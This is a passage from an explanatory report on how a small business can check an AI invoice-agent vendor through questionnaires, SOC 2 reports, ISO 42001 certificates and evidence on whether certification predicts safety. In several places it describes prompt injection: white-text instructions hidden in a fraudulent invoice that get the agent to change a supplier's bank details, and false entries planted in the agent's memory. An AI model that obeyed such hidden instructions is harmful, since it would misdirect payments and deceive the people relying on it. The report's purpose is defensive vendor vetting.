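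Insurance data is more encouraging. The insurance broker Marsh collects answers to a long security self-assessment, and *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, from its parent company Marsh McLennan, matched those answers with insurance claims. In August 2025, Marsh reported that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious cyber incident. If 10 in 100 other organisations had such an incident, fewer than 9 in 100 of those that rehearsed would have one. The rehearsals may not have caused the difference, since organisations that hold them are probably careful in other ways. But the answer is still useful to a buyer if it is a sign of a careful vendor.

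Some answers therefore predict security, at least a little. But Marsh's respondents were describing their own companies for insurance purposes rather than to win a sale, and the results concern company security. None of this research tests whether a vendor's answers predict how its agent will behave.

### How a questionnaire can mislead

Vendors assess themselves in a security questionnaire, and they can lose a sale by being too critical. Yes-or-no questions make this worse because a weak safeguard gets the same "yes" as a strong one. RiskRecon and Cyentia Institute pointed out that a vendor that says it looks for security flaws probably does, but the buyer needs to know whether it does so well enough.

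A buyer can learn much more by asking for evidence than by asking a yes-or-no question. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of vendors are careful, and that 95% of careful vendors and 85% of careless ones answer yes to "Do you protect against prompt injection?" A yes then raises the chance that a vendor is careful from 50% to only 53%. If the buyer instead asks for a dated test report on the finished agent, and 60% of careful vendors but only 5% of careless ones can send it, a vendor that sends the report has a 92% chance of being careful. A vendor that doesn't send one may still be careful.

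Much of the text in a vendor's answers was not written for the buyer who receives it. ComplyDog's *What Is a SIG Questionnaire?* advises vendors that want to prepare in advance to build an "answer bank" and draw on it when a form arrives. A vendor can now use a language model to write answers from the bank, and they will be fluent even if the bank is inaccurate. Buyers use AI too. In the Ponemon survey, 44% of organisations used it in their vendor assessments, and in August 2026 EDUCAUSE (2026) offered a session on using generative AI to analyse HECVAT answers and write follow-up questions. If both sides use AI, a buyer could approve an answer that nobody has checked against the product.

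Answers also go out of date. EDUCAUSE used to help run a shared index of completed HECVATs but retired it on 31 July 2025, after many of them had become outdated. On its compliance site, Salesforce has listed *SIG Lite* (2021), a set of answers for its messaging service Slack, as the "latest version". The answers date from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Agents make the problem more pressing because a vendor can change how an agent behaves overnight just by switching to a different model.

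Small customers may not get an answer at all. Organisations in the Ponemon survey said that 27% of their vendors, on average, never responded, and 60% of respondents typically waited four months or longer for a reply. In a forum thread, *SIG Questionnaire Upload FOR the vendor* (2024), one user explained that vendors such as Microsoft and Salesforce would not fill in the customer's online form, so the customer had to download the vendors' standard answers. A large buyer can sometimes insist on a completed questionnaire. The UMass university system, for instance, tells vendors to keep a completed HECVAT ready, including answers about how their AI features work.

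A small firm can gain some leverage by timing its questions well. *HECVAT Tool with Current Vendors* (Adao, 2020) quotes Frank Barton of Husson University, who had met resistance from existing vendors and found that raising the form at contract renewal got their attention. The 12-person firm should send its questions before it pays for the first month, and should be cautious about taking a discount for paying a year in advance.

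### The value of answers in writing

Questionnaires still have some use despite these faults. Unlike a salesperson's assurance on a call, a written answer leaves a record that the vendor can later be held to. A false answer can have legal consequences, so the vendor's staff may answer more carefully. MVSP also suggests writing its list into the contract, and a small buyer could ask to attach the vendor's answers too.

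Small buyers can read published answers for free, and these often address questions that a much larger customer thought to ask. Zoom, for example, offers commercial customers one standard set of answers through its *Shared Assessments Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) Questionnaire*. The buyer should check what such a set covers. Zoom's page lists four products (Webinars, Phone, Meetings and Team Chat) and 18 subject areas. The current SIG has 21 subject areas, including AI, so Zoom's description seems to follow an older edition.

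A vendor that admits a weakness is usually more believable than one that claims to have none. *SIG Lite 2026* (2026), from the start-up Scope, gives the company's answers as of 31 May and marks everything to which it could not honestly answer yes as "Not yet", with a target of the third or fourth quarter of 2026. This probably loses Scope some sales, but a buyer can easily follow up in December by asking whether the company has done the work.

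### Eight questions for an agent vendor

The firm can ask its most important questions in one email. The questions below are for the $100 invoice agent, and the answers are invented. An evasive answer may be true, but it gives the firm nothing to check.

| Question | Evasive answer | Answer the firm can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What can the agent read and change in our mail and accounting programs, and does it have its own login? | "We follow the principle of least privilege." | "It has its own login. It can read one mail folder and draft bills. Its login has no permission to edit suppliers." |
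| 2. Can any payment go out without a person's approval, including when the agent starts automatically? | "We keep humans in the loop." | "No. The agent can only prepare payments, and your bank releases them after a named user approves. No setting changes this." |
| 3. What do your logs record, how long do you keep them and can we download them? | "We offer enterprise-grade audit trails." | "Every email the agent opens and every record it changes, with the time. We keep them for 90 days, and you can export them from the settings page." |
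| 4. Which model does the agent run on, and will you tell us and repeat your safety tests before you change it? | "We always use the best available model." | "We will name the model and version in writing, email you 14 days before changing it and repeat our safety tests first." |
| 5. Who has tested the finished agent against hidden instructions, when, and how many attacks worked? | "Our model provider has industry-leading safeguards." | "An outside firm made 400 attempts in September 2026, and 12 worked. Its report is attached and describes the attacks." |
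| 6. Which subprocessors (other companies that receive our data) do you use, and what does each one get? | "We only share data with trusted partners." | "Here is the dated list. The model developer receives the text of your invoices. We email customers before adding a company." |
| 7. How soon will you tell us about a breach, or about an attack that made the agent act against a customer? | "We notify customers promptly, as the law requires." | "Within 72 hours of discovering either one, by email to the person you name." |
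| 8. How do we stop the agent in the middle of a job, and how do we delete what it has stored? | "You are always in control of your data." | "The stop button halts the current job. When you leave, we delete your files and the agent's memory within 30 days and confirm it in writing." |

The office manager can check several of these answers during the trial that uses made-up invoices to test the approval step. The log should show every invoice the agent handled. The Minimum Viable Secure Product list requires vendors to keep logs for at least 30 days at no extra charge. Pressing the stop button halfway through a batch will show whether the agent leaves the remaining invoices untouched. The manager should also practise removing the agent's access from the mail program's own settings, in case the vendor's button fails.

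A business can compare the answers to questions 4 and 6. If the vendor rents its model, the model developer or a cloud company hosting it will normally receive the invoice text and should be on the list of subprocessors. If neither is listed, the vendor should explain how it runs the model without them.

An answer to question 5 needs the test results as well as the testing company's name. HubSpot named PacketLabs, but the results were missing. The invented answer gives an attack success rate of 3%, which sounds worse than "industry-leading safeguards" but is far more useful. How reassuring that rate is depends on how hard the attackers tried. The rate also applies to the model that the agent was using in September, so question 4 asks whether the vendor will repeat its tests before a change.

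Question 7 mentions attacks on the agent separately because the usual promises to report breaches may not cover them. The Minimum Viable Secure Product list gives vendors 72 hours to report breaches that affect sensitive information. If a hidden instruction made another customer's agent pay the wrong account, the vendor might reasonably say that nobody had breached its systems, and the 12-person firm would never hear of an attack that could work on its own agent.

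The firm cannot watch the vendor delete anything, so the deletion part of question 8 needs a promise in the contract, as does the notice period in question 7. The Cyber Readiness Institute suggests asking for a "kill switch" for the agent's memory, so that a customer can remove a password the agent has picked up by accident. The institute also warns that attackers can plant false information in that memory to influence what the agent does later. A stored copy of one bad invoice could then keep causing trouble after someone has deleted the email.

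If the vendor sends only a link to its trust page, the firm can look for the answers there and ask again about whatever is missing. Questions 1 and 2 matter most for an agent that handles payments. A vendor that won't answer those two should not get access to the accounting program, however good its other answers are.

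## What SOC 2 reports and ISO 42001 certificates examine

Unlike a questionnaire, a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate is based on evidence that an outsider has examined, although the vendor chooses and pays that outsider. Suppose the vendor of the $100 invoice agent replies to the 12-person firm with an 80-page SOC 2 report and a one-page ISO 42001 certificate. The people who issued them examined how the vendor runs its business, and the office manager has to work out how much of that concerns the agent.

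### How a SOC 2 examination works

For a SOC 2 report, the vendor's management first writes a description of the system it wants an auditor to examine. The description covers what the service does, what the vendor has promised its customers, the software, people and data involved, and the controls. It should also disclose serious incidents, such as a control failure that kept the vendor from meeting its promises. Management then signs an assertion, a formal statement that the description is fair and the controls are adequate. An independent accounting firm tests those claims and gives an opinion. The AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2 Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) contains the assertion, the description, the auditor's report, and the tests with their results. The AICPA does not prescribe a format for the description, so reports from two vendors can look different.

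The vendor also decides which parts of its business the audit covers. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) can be applied to an entire company or to only one subsidiary or division. A company that sells a bookkeeping program and an invoice agent could obtain a report on the bookkeeping program alone and put a SOC 2 badge on both sales pages. OneTrust, which sells compliance software, has a report for its OneTrust Platform. OT Technology's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation*, also on OneTrust's website, covers a different product and period. Customers who received the wrong report would learn little about the product they had bought.

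The auditor compares the controls with the AICPA's criteria in up to five categories:

- Security concerns protection against unauthorised access and damage.
- Availability concerns whether the service is up when the vendor has promised it will be.
- Processing integrity concerns whether the system's work is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.
- Confidentiality concerns the protection of information that the vendor has agreed to keep confidential.
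- Privacy concerns the handling of personal information.

Nearly every report includes security, which has 33 criteria, and the vendor decides which other categories to add. Processing integrity is the closest to what the 12-person firm wants to know, because entering an invoice twice is a processing error. ContractPod Technologies sells AI software for handling contracts, but its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) does not cover processing integrity. Neither does Automation Consultants' *A Type 2 Independent Services Auditor's Report on Controls Relevant to Security* (2025). Prog Leasing's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers all five categories.

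| Company | Period | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Automation Consultants | April to October 2025 | Security |
| ContractPod Technologies | October 2023 to September 2024 | Security, availability, confidentiality |
| OneTrust | October 2024 to September 2025 | Security, availability, confidentiality |
| OT Technology | May 2025 to April 2026 | Security, availability, confidentiality |
| Prog Leasing | July 2024 to June 2025 | All five |

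Five reports are too few to show what is typical, but they show how much reports for the same badge can differ. If a report includes processing integrity, the auditor considers whether the vendor has suitable controls over processing, such as checks on incoming data, and whether those controls worked. Even that report wouldn't give the firm an error rate.

### Types, tests and exceptions

SOC 2 reports come in the same two types as SAS 70 reports. Type 1 covers the design of the controls on a single date. Type 2, which many vendors still write as "Type II", also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

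Suppose one of the vendor's controls is to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether that process is suitable and in place. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also gets a list of the people who left during the period, picks some, and compares each person's last day with the date their account was closed.

Auditors can also ask staff about a control, watch someone carry it out or repeat it themselves. Asking is not enough on its own, because staff may describe what should happen rather than what does. The tables near the end of the report usually list each control, the test and the result. If the test for most controls is just "inquired of management", the report is weak.

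When a control operates hundreds of times a year, the auditor normally checks a sample. If a large vendor closes 5% of departing employees' accounts late and its auditor checks 25 departures, the auditor has a 28% chance of finding no late closures. If 10% were late, the chance would be about 7%. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that a control doesn't fail often, but it can't rule out occasional failures, and an intruder may need only one account left open.

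When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception, which some reports call a deviation, and then judges how much it matters. If one of the 25 accounts stayed open for nine days, but nobody used it and the vendor reviews all accounts every month, the auditor may conclude that the vendor still met the criterion. A vendor can therefore receive a favourable opinion despite several exceptions. Management often adds a response to each exception, but the auditor has not normally examined what management promises there.

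The opinion takes one of four forms.

| Opinion | What the auditor concluded | What a small buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The description was fair and the controls met the criteria in all material respects | Read the exceptions anyway |
| Qualified | The same, "except for" a stated problem | Ask what the vendor has changed since |
| Adverse | The problems were serious and widespread | Look for another vendor |
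| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion | Treat the controls as unaudited |

AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* gives auditors model wording for a disclaimer, in which they decline to give an opinion because a "scope limitation" kept them from obtaining necessary evidence. Buyers can't tell a report with a disclaimer from any other without reading it, and the vendor can still put "SOC 2" on its website.

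### Duties left to customers and other companies

A vendor's controls usually depend on controls operated by others. In the report from Automation Consultants, the chief technology officer asserts that the company's controls met its commitments, provided that customers and certain suppliers also operated the controls the company assumed they would. This wording is normal, and AICPA's *Illustrative Management Assertion and Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* includes a version for auditors and vendors to adapt.

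SOC 2 reports list the safeguards that customers are expected to provide, called "complementary user entity controls". For the invoice agent, these might include removing former employees from the agent's user list, keeping the approval step switched on, limiting the agent's permissions and reading its logs. The auditor does not check whether customers do these things. If the 12-person firm never reads the list of controls, it may be relying on a safeguard that the vendor expected the firm to provide.

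A vendor's security also depends on its suppliers. If it rents computers from a cloud company, it relies on that company's locks and staff. The vendor can include the supplier in the examination or "carve out" the supplier, which means the report describes what the supplier does but the auditor doesn't test its controls. Most large suppliers won't let every customer's auditor in, so carving them out is the practical choice. As a result, an invoice agent's vendor can have a SOC 2 report even though the auditor never tested the controls of the company whose model reads the invoices.

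A supplier of this kind is a "subservice organization" in SOC 2 reports. The report should list only suppliers whose controls the vendor needs to meet its commitments, so its list may not match the vendor's list of subprocessors. For example, a vendor might pass invoice text to a model developer but treat the developer as an ordinary supplier and leave it off the report's list. The firm should compare the two lists and ask about any company that receives its data but isn't in the report. The model developer may have its own SOC 2 report, which can show how well it protects data, but the developer's auditor will not have looked at this vendor's agent.

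### An opinion with restricted circulation

The SOC 2 criteria describe aims, such as limiting access to people who need it, rather than setting a pass mark. Each vendor chooses its own controls to meet those aims. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) notes that the AICPA's document does not define the controls. One vendor might require its staff to log in with a physical security key, and another might send them a code by text message. Both could receive an unqualified opinion, even though the first method is much harder to defeat.

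In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the vendor's own account of its controls, for a past date or period. The AICPA doesn't approve the report or issue a certificate, so "SOC 2 certified" repeats the mistake NetSuite made about SAS 70. The phrase may be innocent shorthand, but it suggests that every holder has met a common safety standard.

Vendors can't give the full report to everyone. OneTrust restricts its report to specified users, meaning its management, customers and others with "sufficient knowledge and understanding" of the service. Someone who doesn't know which duties fall to customers, or which suppliers the auditor left out, could easily infer too much from the opinion. The test tables may also contain details useful to an intruder.

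A prospective customer can usually obtain a SOC 2 report by signing a confidentiality agreement, which is an improvement on SAS 70. But the report is restricted to readers who are expected to understand the system, and no one at the 12-person firm does. Before signing the agreement, the firm should ask the vendor whether it may show the report to its outside IT provider or insurer. A SOC 3 report gives an opinion without the detailed tests and exceptions, so if the vendor offers only that, the firm should ask for the SOC 2 report as well.

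### How ISO 42001 works

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, published ISO 42001, the standard on managing AI, in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set up a "management system", which means policies, named responsibilities and regular reviews. Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI can apply the standard, so a vendor's certificate might cover how its own staff use AI at work but not the agent it sells.

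The vendor first decides the scope and writes an AI policy. It then carries out a risk assessment, listing what could go wrong, judging how likely and how serious each event would be, and deciding which risks to accept. For the invoice agent, one risk is that a hidden instruction causes it to change a supplier's bank details. The vendor might remove the agent's permission to edit supplier records, add a filter that looks for suspicious text, or accept the risk as it stands.

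The standard separately requires an impact assessment, which covers the effects on people and society. For a misdirected payment, a risk assessment might cover the vendor's refunds and lost customers. The impact assessment should also cover the effect on the small supplier who doesn't get paid that week. The vendor has to repeat these assessments at planned intervals and when it makes significant changes.

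Next, the vendor compares its safeguards with a list of 38 reference controls in an annex to the standard. In its statement of applicability, it records which controls it uses and why it included or excluded each one. A vendor that rents its model might reasonably exclude some controls on training data, but it would be harder to justify leaving out the controls on testing or event logs. The statement is often more informative than the certificate. The firm can ask for it, though the vendor does not have to share it.

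After the vendor completes an internal audit and a management review, an outside certifier usually visits in two stages. It first checks whether the documents and plans are ready, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the vendor follows them. The certifier records any failure to meet the standard as a nonconformity. The vendor must fix major nonconformities before it can get a certificate, but an acceptable plan for fixing minor ones may be enough. Certificates normally last three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the system, and does a fuller audit before renewal. An agent vendor could change its model several times between two visits.

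Independent certifiers, not ISO, issue ISO 42001 certificates. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that certifiers are competent and impartial. ISO 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate an audit's length. Before then, some certifiers issued ISO 42001 certificates under more general rules. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so the firm should look for an accreditation body's mark and then find the certificate in that body's directory or the certifier's. "Aligned with ISO 42001" means only that the vendor thinks it follows the standard.

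### How ISO 27001 differs

ISO 27001 has the same structure as ISO 42001 and is easy to confuse with it, but it covers information security. Under ISO 27001, an organisation must assess how it could lose control of information, find it altered or be unable to reach it. The certificate is useful evidence that a vendor protects the credentials that give it access to customers' inboxes. The standard does not require the vendor to assess how an AI system might affect people.

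According to Control Institute's *Audit Criteria*, an ISO 27001 audit checks a company against the standard's clauses and the reference controls the company has selected, while a SOC 2 examination uses the AICPA's criteria. An auditor's conclusion under one therefore can't substitute for a conclusion under the other, even if both cover the same password policy.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 |
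|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over a described system | Management of information security | Management of AI |
| Examiner | Licensed accounting firm | Certifier, preferably accredited | Certifier, preferably accredited |
| What the buyer normally gets | Opinion, description, tests and exceptions | Certificate | Certificate |
| Time covered | A past date or period | Three years, with surveillance audits | Three years, with surveillance audits |
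| Maximum attack success rate | None | None | None |

A SOC 2 report gives the firm far more to read than an ISO 42001 certificate, although ISO 42001 is the standard specific to AI. The ISO certifier also writes a detailed audit report, but the vendor usually doesn't share it.

### No required level of safe behaviour

Suppose two vendors each have a specialist try 400 times to trick their invoice agent with hidden instructions. The first agent follows the instructions in 12 attempts, an attack success rate of 3%, and the second does so in 120, or 30%. Both vendors could hold an ISO 42001 certificate and an unqualified SOC 2 opinion.

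A SOC 2 auditor assesses whether a vendor's controls achieve what the vendor has committed to. If the second vendor has promised to encrypt invoices and keep the service running, the auditor can test those promises, but has much less to test on hidden instructions if the vendor has promised nothing about them. ISO 42001 is more relevant here because its reference controls include testing an AI system and monitoring it in use. But the vendor sets its own criteria for an acceptable result, so it could record the 30% figure, plan improvements and have management accept the risk in the meantime. A capable certifier should question that decision, but the standard sets no maximum, whether 5% or any other figure.

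ISO 42001 sets no maximum error rate, for good reasons. It has to suit a hospital's scanning software as well as an invoice agent, and no single rate would make sense for both. A fixed limit would also tempt vendors to test their agents with easy attacks. A well-run management system still has some value for safety, because somebody is responsible for testing, the vendor keeps records of incidents, and a customer who reports an odd payment is more likely to get a serious answer. But a small business can't infer from a SOC 2 report or an ISO 42001 certificate how often the agent will do the wrong thing.

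Auditors usually check a sample of records. If an auditor picks 25 invoices that the agent processed and finds every figure correct, that is some evidence about how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes. Like a year without incidents, it is almost no evidence of whether the agent can resist attacks.

### AI evidence under the 2017 criteria

The SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, years before companies sold agents built on language models. In 2022 the AICPA revised the "points of focus", which are notes on what a company and its auditor might consider under each criterion. Colby explained that the criteria themselves did not change, though EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned that some companies might need to change their controls and disclosures. The security consultancy Tevora (2026) confirmed in August that the same versions were still in use.

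Auditors have to fit AI under the existing headings. The accounting firm Baker Tilly, for example, suggests that SOC 2 reports for companies using AI can cover controls on unauthorised access, anonymised data, and data retention and deletion. These controls are useful, but they would be just as useful for an ordinary database. An auditor might also treat a switch from one model to another as a software change under these headings, and ask who approved it and what tests the vendor ran first. That works less well if the model developer alters the model without changing its name, because the vendor may have no record of a change for the auditor to inspect.

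A Cloud Security Alliance note describes auditors improvising evidence for AI. The note promotes the alliance's own AI programme, but the problem it describes is real. Auditors can reasonably disagree about whether a screenshot of a filter's settings is enough or whether the vendor should show that the filter stops attacks. EY reports growing pressure on vague control descriptions in general, and thinks that "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated" may no longer suffice. By the same reasoning, "the company maintains safeguards against prompt injection" is too vague.

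Working out who did what is a harder problem. To check whether a change was legitimate, an auditor normally looks for the person who requested it and the person who approved it. But EY observes in its discussion of SOC reports that agents can make decisions and act with much less human involvement. There may be no request for a particular action, only a general instruction somebody gave weeks earlier.

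Suppose the invoice agent uses the owner's login, and the accounting program records at 2.14 a.m. that the owner changed a supplier's bank details. The owner may have made the change while working late. The agent may have correctly copied new details from a genuine letter, or it may have followed instructions hidden in white text in a fraudulent invoice. The log entry is identical in all three cases. Giving the agent its own login would distinguish the first case from the other two, but telling those two apart also requires a record of what the agent read before it acted.

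*AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点* (三村, 2026), a Japanese guide to auditing agents that borrow human identities, says AI agents create a blind spot in SOC 2 access management. It recommends that companies revisit the SOC 2 criteria on access, system changes and outside suppliers, and review agents' identities, permissions, logs and retirement. Retirement is easy to overlook because a firm may forget that an agent it once tried still has a working login.

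A vendor's SOC 2 report will seldom settle such questions for the 12-person firm, because the suspicious entry is in the firm's accounting program. Another company provides that program, and it is outside the system the vendor described. The firm has to arrange the separate login and keep the logs itself.

### The AICPA's proposed update

The AICPA has now proposed new criteria. AICPA's *Audit & Assurance* page dates the announcement to 28 October 2026, ten days after news of a separate AI offering with AIUC, the company behind a certificate for agents called AIUC-1. The proposal would reorganise the whole SOC 2 framework, merging criteria that overlap and removing some that are no longer necessary. On AI, according to Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, it has new points of focus on seven subjects:

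- AI governance
- monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data that a model learns from
- disclosure of AI-generated outputs
- management of training data
- risks from automated decisions

Of these, prompt manipulation matters most for the invoice agent because it appears to include prompt injection. The new text would give an auditor a reason to ask what the vendor does about hidden instructions, and the vendor a reason to prepare an answer.

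But these are points of focus rather than criteria. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says that under current guidance, a company's controls do not have to address every point. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion as a whole. If the AICPA keeps that rule, a vendor could still receive an unqualified opinion without measuring how often attacks on its agent succeed. Umesh's account also does not suggest that the proposal would set a maximum rate.

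The description of the system may change too. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported a second proposal in November, on how companies describe the system under examination. This could matter a lot to buyers, because the description is where a vendor would say which agent and model the report covers. The accounting firm KPMG also expects more attention to AI in that part of the report. Its webcast announcement, *The future of SOC reporting*, lists the description among the main AI considerations, along with whether the audit team knows enough about AI to do the work.

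The AICPA is accepting comments on the October proposal until 15 January 2027. If it approves the new criteria, they will apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027, although vendors may adopt them earlier. A vendor whose twelve-month period began on that date would not have a report until early 2029. The firm can ask its vendor whether it plans to adopt the criteria early. Until the vendor adopts them, its report will cover prompt injection in any detail only if the vendor and its auditor choose to include it.

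### A reading order for a SOC 2 report

A non-specialist can skip most of the 80 pages. Reading in the following order should take about an hour, and the firm can stop at the first step if the report covers something else.

1. **Product.** Look for the agent's name on the cover and in the description. If only the company's name appears, or the name of an older product, ask the vendor to confirm in writing whether the agent was part of the examination.

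2. **Period.** Check whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2, and when the period ended. ContractPod Technologies' 2024 report ended in September of that year, so a buyer who found it now should ask for a newer one. Vendors sometimes send a "bridge letter" to cover the months since the last report. It is the vendor's own statement, and no auditor has tested it.

3. **Opinion.** Go to the auditor's report, which is separate from management's assertion, and look for "except for", "adverse" or "do not express an opinion".

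4. **Exceptions.** Search the test tables for "exception" and "deviation". Failures in removing access or approving software changes deserve a question to the vendor. A late training course for one employee probably doesn't.

5. **Carve-outs.** Find the list of subservice organizations and look for the model developer and the hosting company. Ask the vendor how it checks any that the auditor left out.

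6. **Customer duties.** Copy the list of complementary user entity controls and put someone's name beside each item. If nobody at the firm can do one of them, ask the vendor what happens without it.

7. **Auditor's licence and peer review.** The opinion is only as good as the accounting firm behind it. For a US firm, look up the licence on the state accountancy board's website or on CPAverify, a free national database. Then search the AICPA's public file for the firm's latest peer review, in which other accountants inspect a selection of its work, normally every three years. The result is "pass", "pass with deficiencies" or "fail". Not every firm is in the public file, so the vendor may have to ask its auditor for a copy.

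## Whether audited vendors turn out safer

A genuine SOC 2 report shows that an auditor examined a vendor's controls, but it doesn't show that audited vendors have fewer breaches than unaudited ones. One of the clearest comparisons of this kind involves privacy seals, an older badge that websites displayed in the 2000s.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe checked websites' privacy policies and let the sites display its seal for a fee. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* compared the list of seal holders with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots visited websites, downloaded the programs on offer and typed a new email address into each form to see how much junk mail followed. Edelman took his sample of more than 500,000 popular sites from a major internet provider's data.

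Edelman reported in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that 5.4% of TRUSTe's certified sites were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Most certified sites were fine, but a visitor who saw the seal had slightly more reason to worry than one who didn't. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman looked only at "complex" commercial sites, to check whether it might arise because sites that want a seal have more forms and downloads that can go wrong.

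Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the worst sellers are the most eager for a signal of quality. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains a lot. In a hypothetical market of 10,000 sites, 300 are dishonest, and 10% of the honest sites and 25% of the dishonest ones apply for a seal. If the certifier approves every applicant, 75 of its 1,045 certified sites are dishonest, or 7.2%, compared with 2.5% of the rest. If it rejects 60 of the dishonest applicants, the figures become 1.5% and 3.2%, so whether a seal is a good or bad sign depends on how carefully the certifier checks.

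Certifiers may have little reason to be careful because, as Edelman (2006) pointed out, they earn a fee for each certificate they issue and nothing for turning an applicant away. But a competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that it had a little value.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's study, replying that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since rejecting applicants helps only if the certifier rejects the dishonest ones. A better objection is that the seal concerned privacy while SiteAdvisor looked for junk mail and unwanted software, so a site could follow its privacy policy and still get a bad rating. This mismatch weakens the study as evidence about TRUSTe's privacy reviews, but it matters less for visitors, who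 probably took the seal to mean that the site was safe in general. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and disclosed it.

In November 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe of missing more than 1,000 annual reviews of certified companies between 2006 and January 2013, although its website said that it reviewed every company each year. The agency also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, and the FTC made its order final in March 2015. Some visitors to certified sites were relying on out-of-date reviews and had no way to tell which sites were affected, though the case doesn't prove that certified sites were worse than others.

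### Breach rates among certified companies

Repeating Edelman's comparison for SOC 2 would be difficult. There is no public register of SOC 2 reports, vendors restrict who may read them, and many companies never disclose their breaches. Companies with reports also tend to be larger than those without, so they attract more attackers and more news coverage.

HITRUST, whose security certificate is common in US health care, reported that 0.59% of the environments it had certified suffered a breach in 2024. An "environment" is only the part of a company that HITRUST examined, so a breach elsewhere in the company doesn't count. The figure also has no comparison group of similar organisations without the certificate, so it doesn't show whether certified organisations are safer.

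Even a fair comparison could mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to get certified. Suppose that careful companies have a 1% chance of a breach each year and careless ones a 4% chance, and that certification changes neither. If 80% of certified companies are careful but only 40% of the others are, the yearly breach rate will be 1.6% for certified companies and 2.8% for the others. The certified companies' rate would be 43% lower even though certification prevented no breaches.

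The certificate could still help the 12-person firm. The firm wants a careful vendor, whether the audit made the vendor careful or careful vendors are just more likely to get audited. That distinction matters much more to a regulator deciding whether to require audits. But the firm can't tell whether SOC 2 works like this example or like TRUSTe's seal. A report will tend to put off careless vendors only if it takes a lot of effort to obtain.

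### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits, and its selling point is speed. According to Inc., it raised $32 million in July 2025 at a $300 million valuation, and in January 2026 it claimed more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries.

In December 2025, an anonymous emailer told a few hundred of those customers that a Delve spreadsheet with links to confidential audit reports was open to anyone on the internet, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote to customers that human error had exposed a document linking to draft reports, but that the claims about the audits were false. On 19 March 2026, DeepDelver, a writer who claimed to work for one of the affected customers, published an analysis of the leaked drafts. The analysis, *Delve* (2026), alleged that the company had been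 writing auditors' conclusions for them.

DeepDelver found 494 draft SOC 2 reports among the leaked files, and 493 of them contained the same clumsy sentence about software that scans devices. This shows that the drafts came from a template, which Delve does not deny. Some drafts were evidently test files, with strings such as "sdf" in place of a company name, so the files don't represent 494 audited companies.

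The test results are more troubling. According to DeepDelver, the same four controls were marked untestable in all 259 drafts of Type II reports because no relevant event had occurred. The stated reasons for three of them were that no company had suffered a security incident, lost a client or significantly changed its key staff. The fourth control required cyber insurance, but the result listed for it was about incidents, which have no bearing on whether a company holds a policy. If 95% of companies went through an audit period without an important staff change, the chance that all 259 would do so is about 1 in 590,000.

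Delve (undated) answered the main allegations point by point in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*.

| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before they had seen any evidence | Delve provides a draft, then licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report |
| Shared wording | Only details such as the company's name, description and diagrams changed | Companies use standard controls, so overlap is normal, and the templates came from auditors |
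| Evidence | Customers adopted ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place | The minutes were templates for customers to review and edit |
| Auditors | Firms in India signed whatever Delve sent them | The auditors are independent and accredited, and customers may choose their own |
| Automation | Only 14 of the product's integrations were real | The product supports more than 120 |

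Delve's explanation for the shared wording is reasonable, since the AICPA publishes model text for auditors and two honest reports can have a lot of language in common. But Delve does not explain in its response why a draft would already contain test results, when it says that auditors test the controls after the customer has edited the draft.

Comparing draft reports with final ones could settle the question, since an auditor who did the tests would almost certainly have had to change something. DeepDelver made this comparison for a company called Ziina and found no difference except a digital signature, and reported the same for other customers. The auditors' working papers, the notes and evidence they must keep to support an opinion, would be even better evidence, but neither side has produced them.

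DeepDelver estimated that over six months at least 99% of Delve's customers had used one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001, and alleged that the two were one operation with almost no US presence. The location of an auditor's staff is weak evidence of the quality of their work. One draft provides better evidence, because it had the name of a third firm, Accorian, on the cover and Accorp's licence number under the conclusion. DeepDelver did not accuse every auditor that worked with Delve's customers. Prescient Assurance's report for the app-building company Lovable had tests and conclusions specific to Lovable, though DeepDelver thought Delve had supplied a templated description of the company.

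### What happened to Delve and its customers

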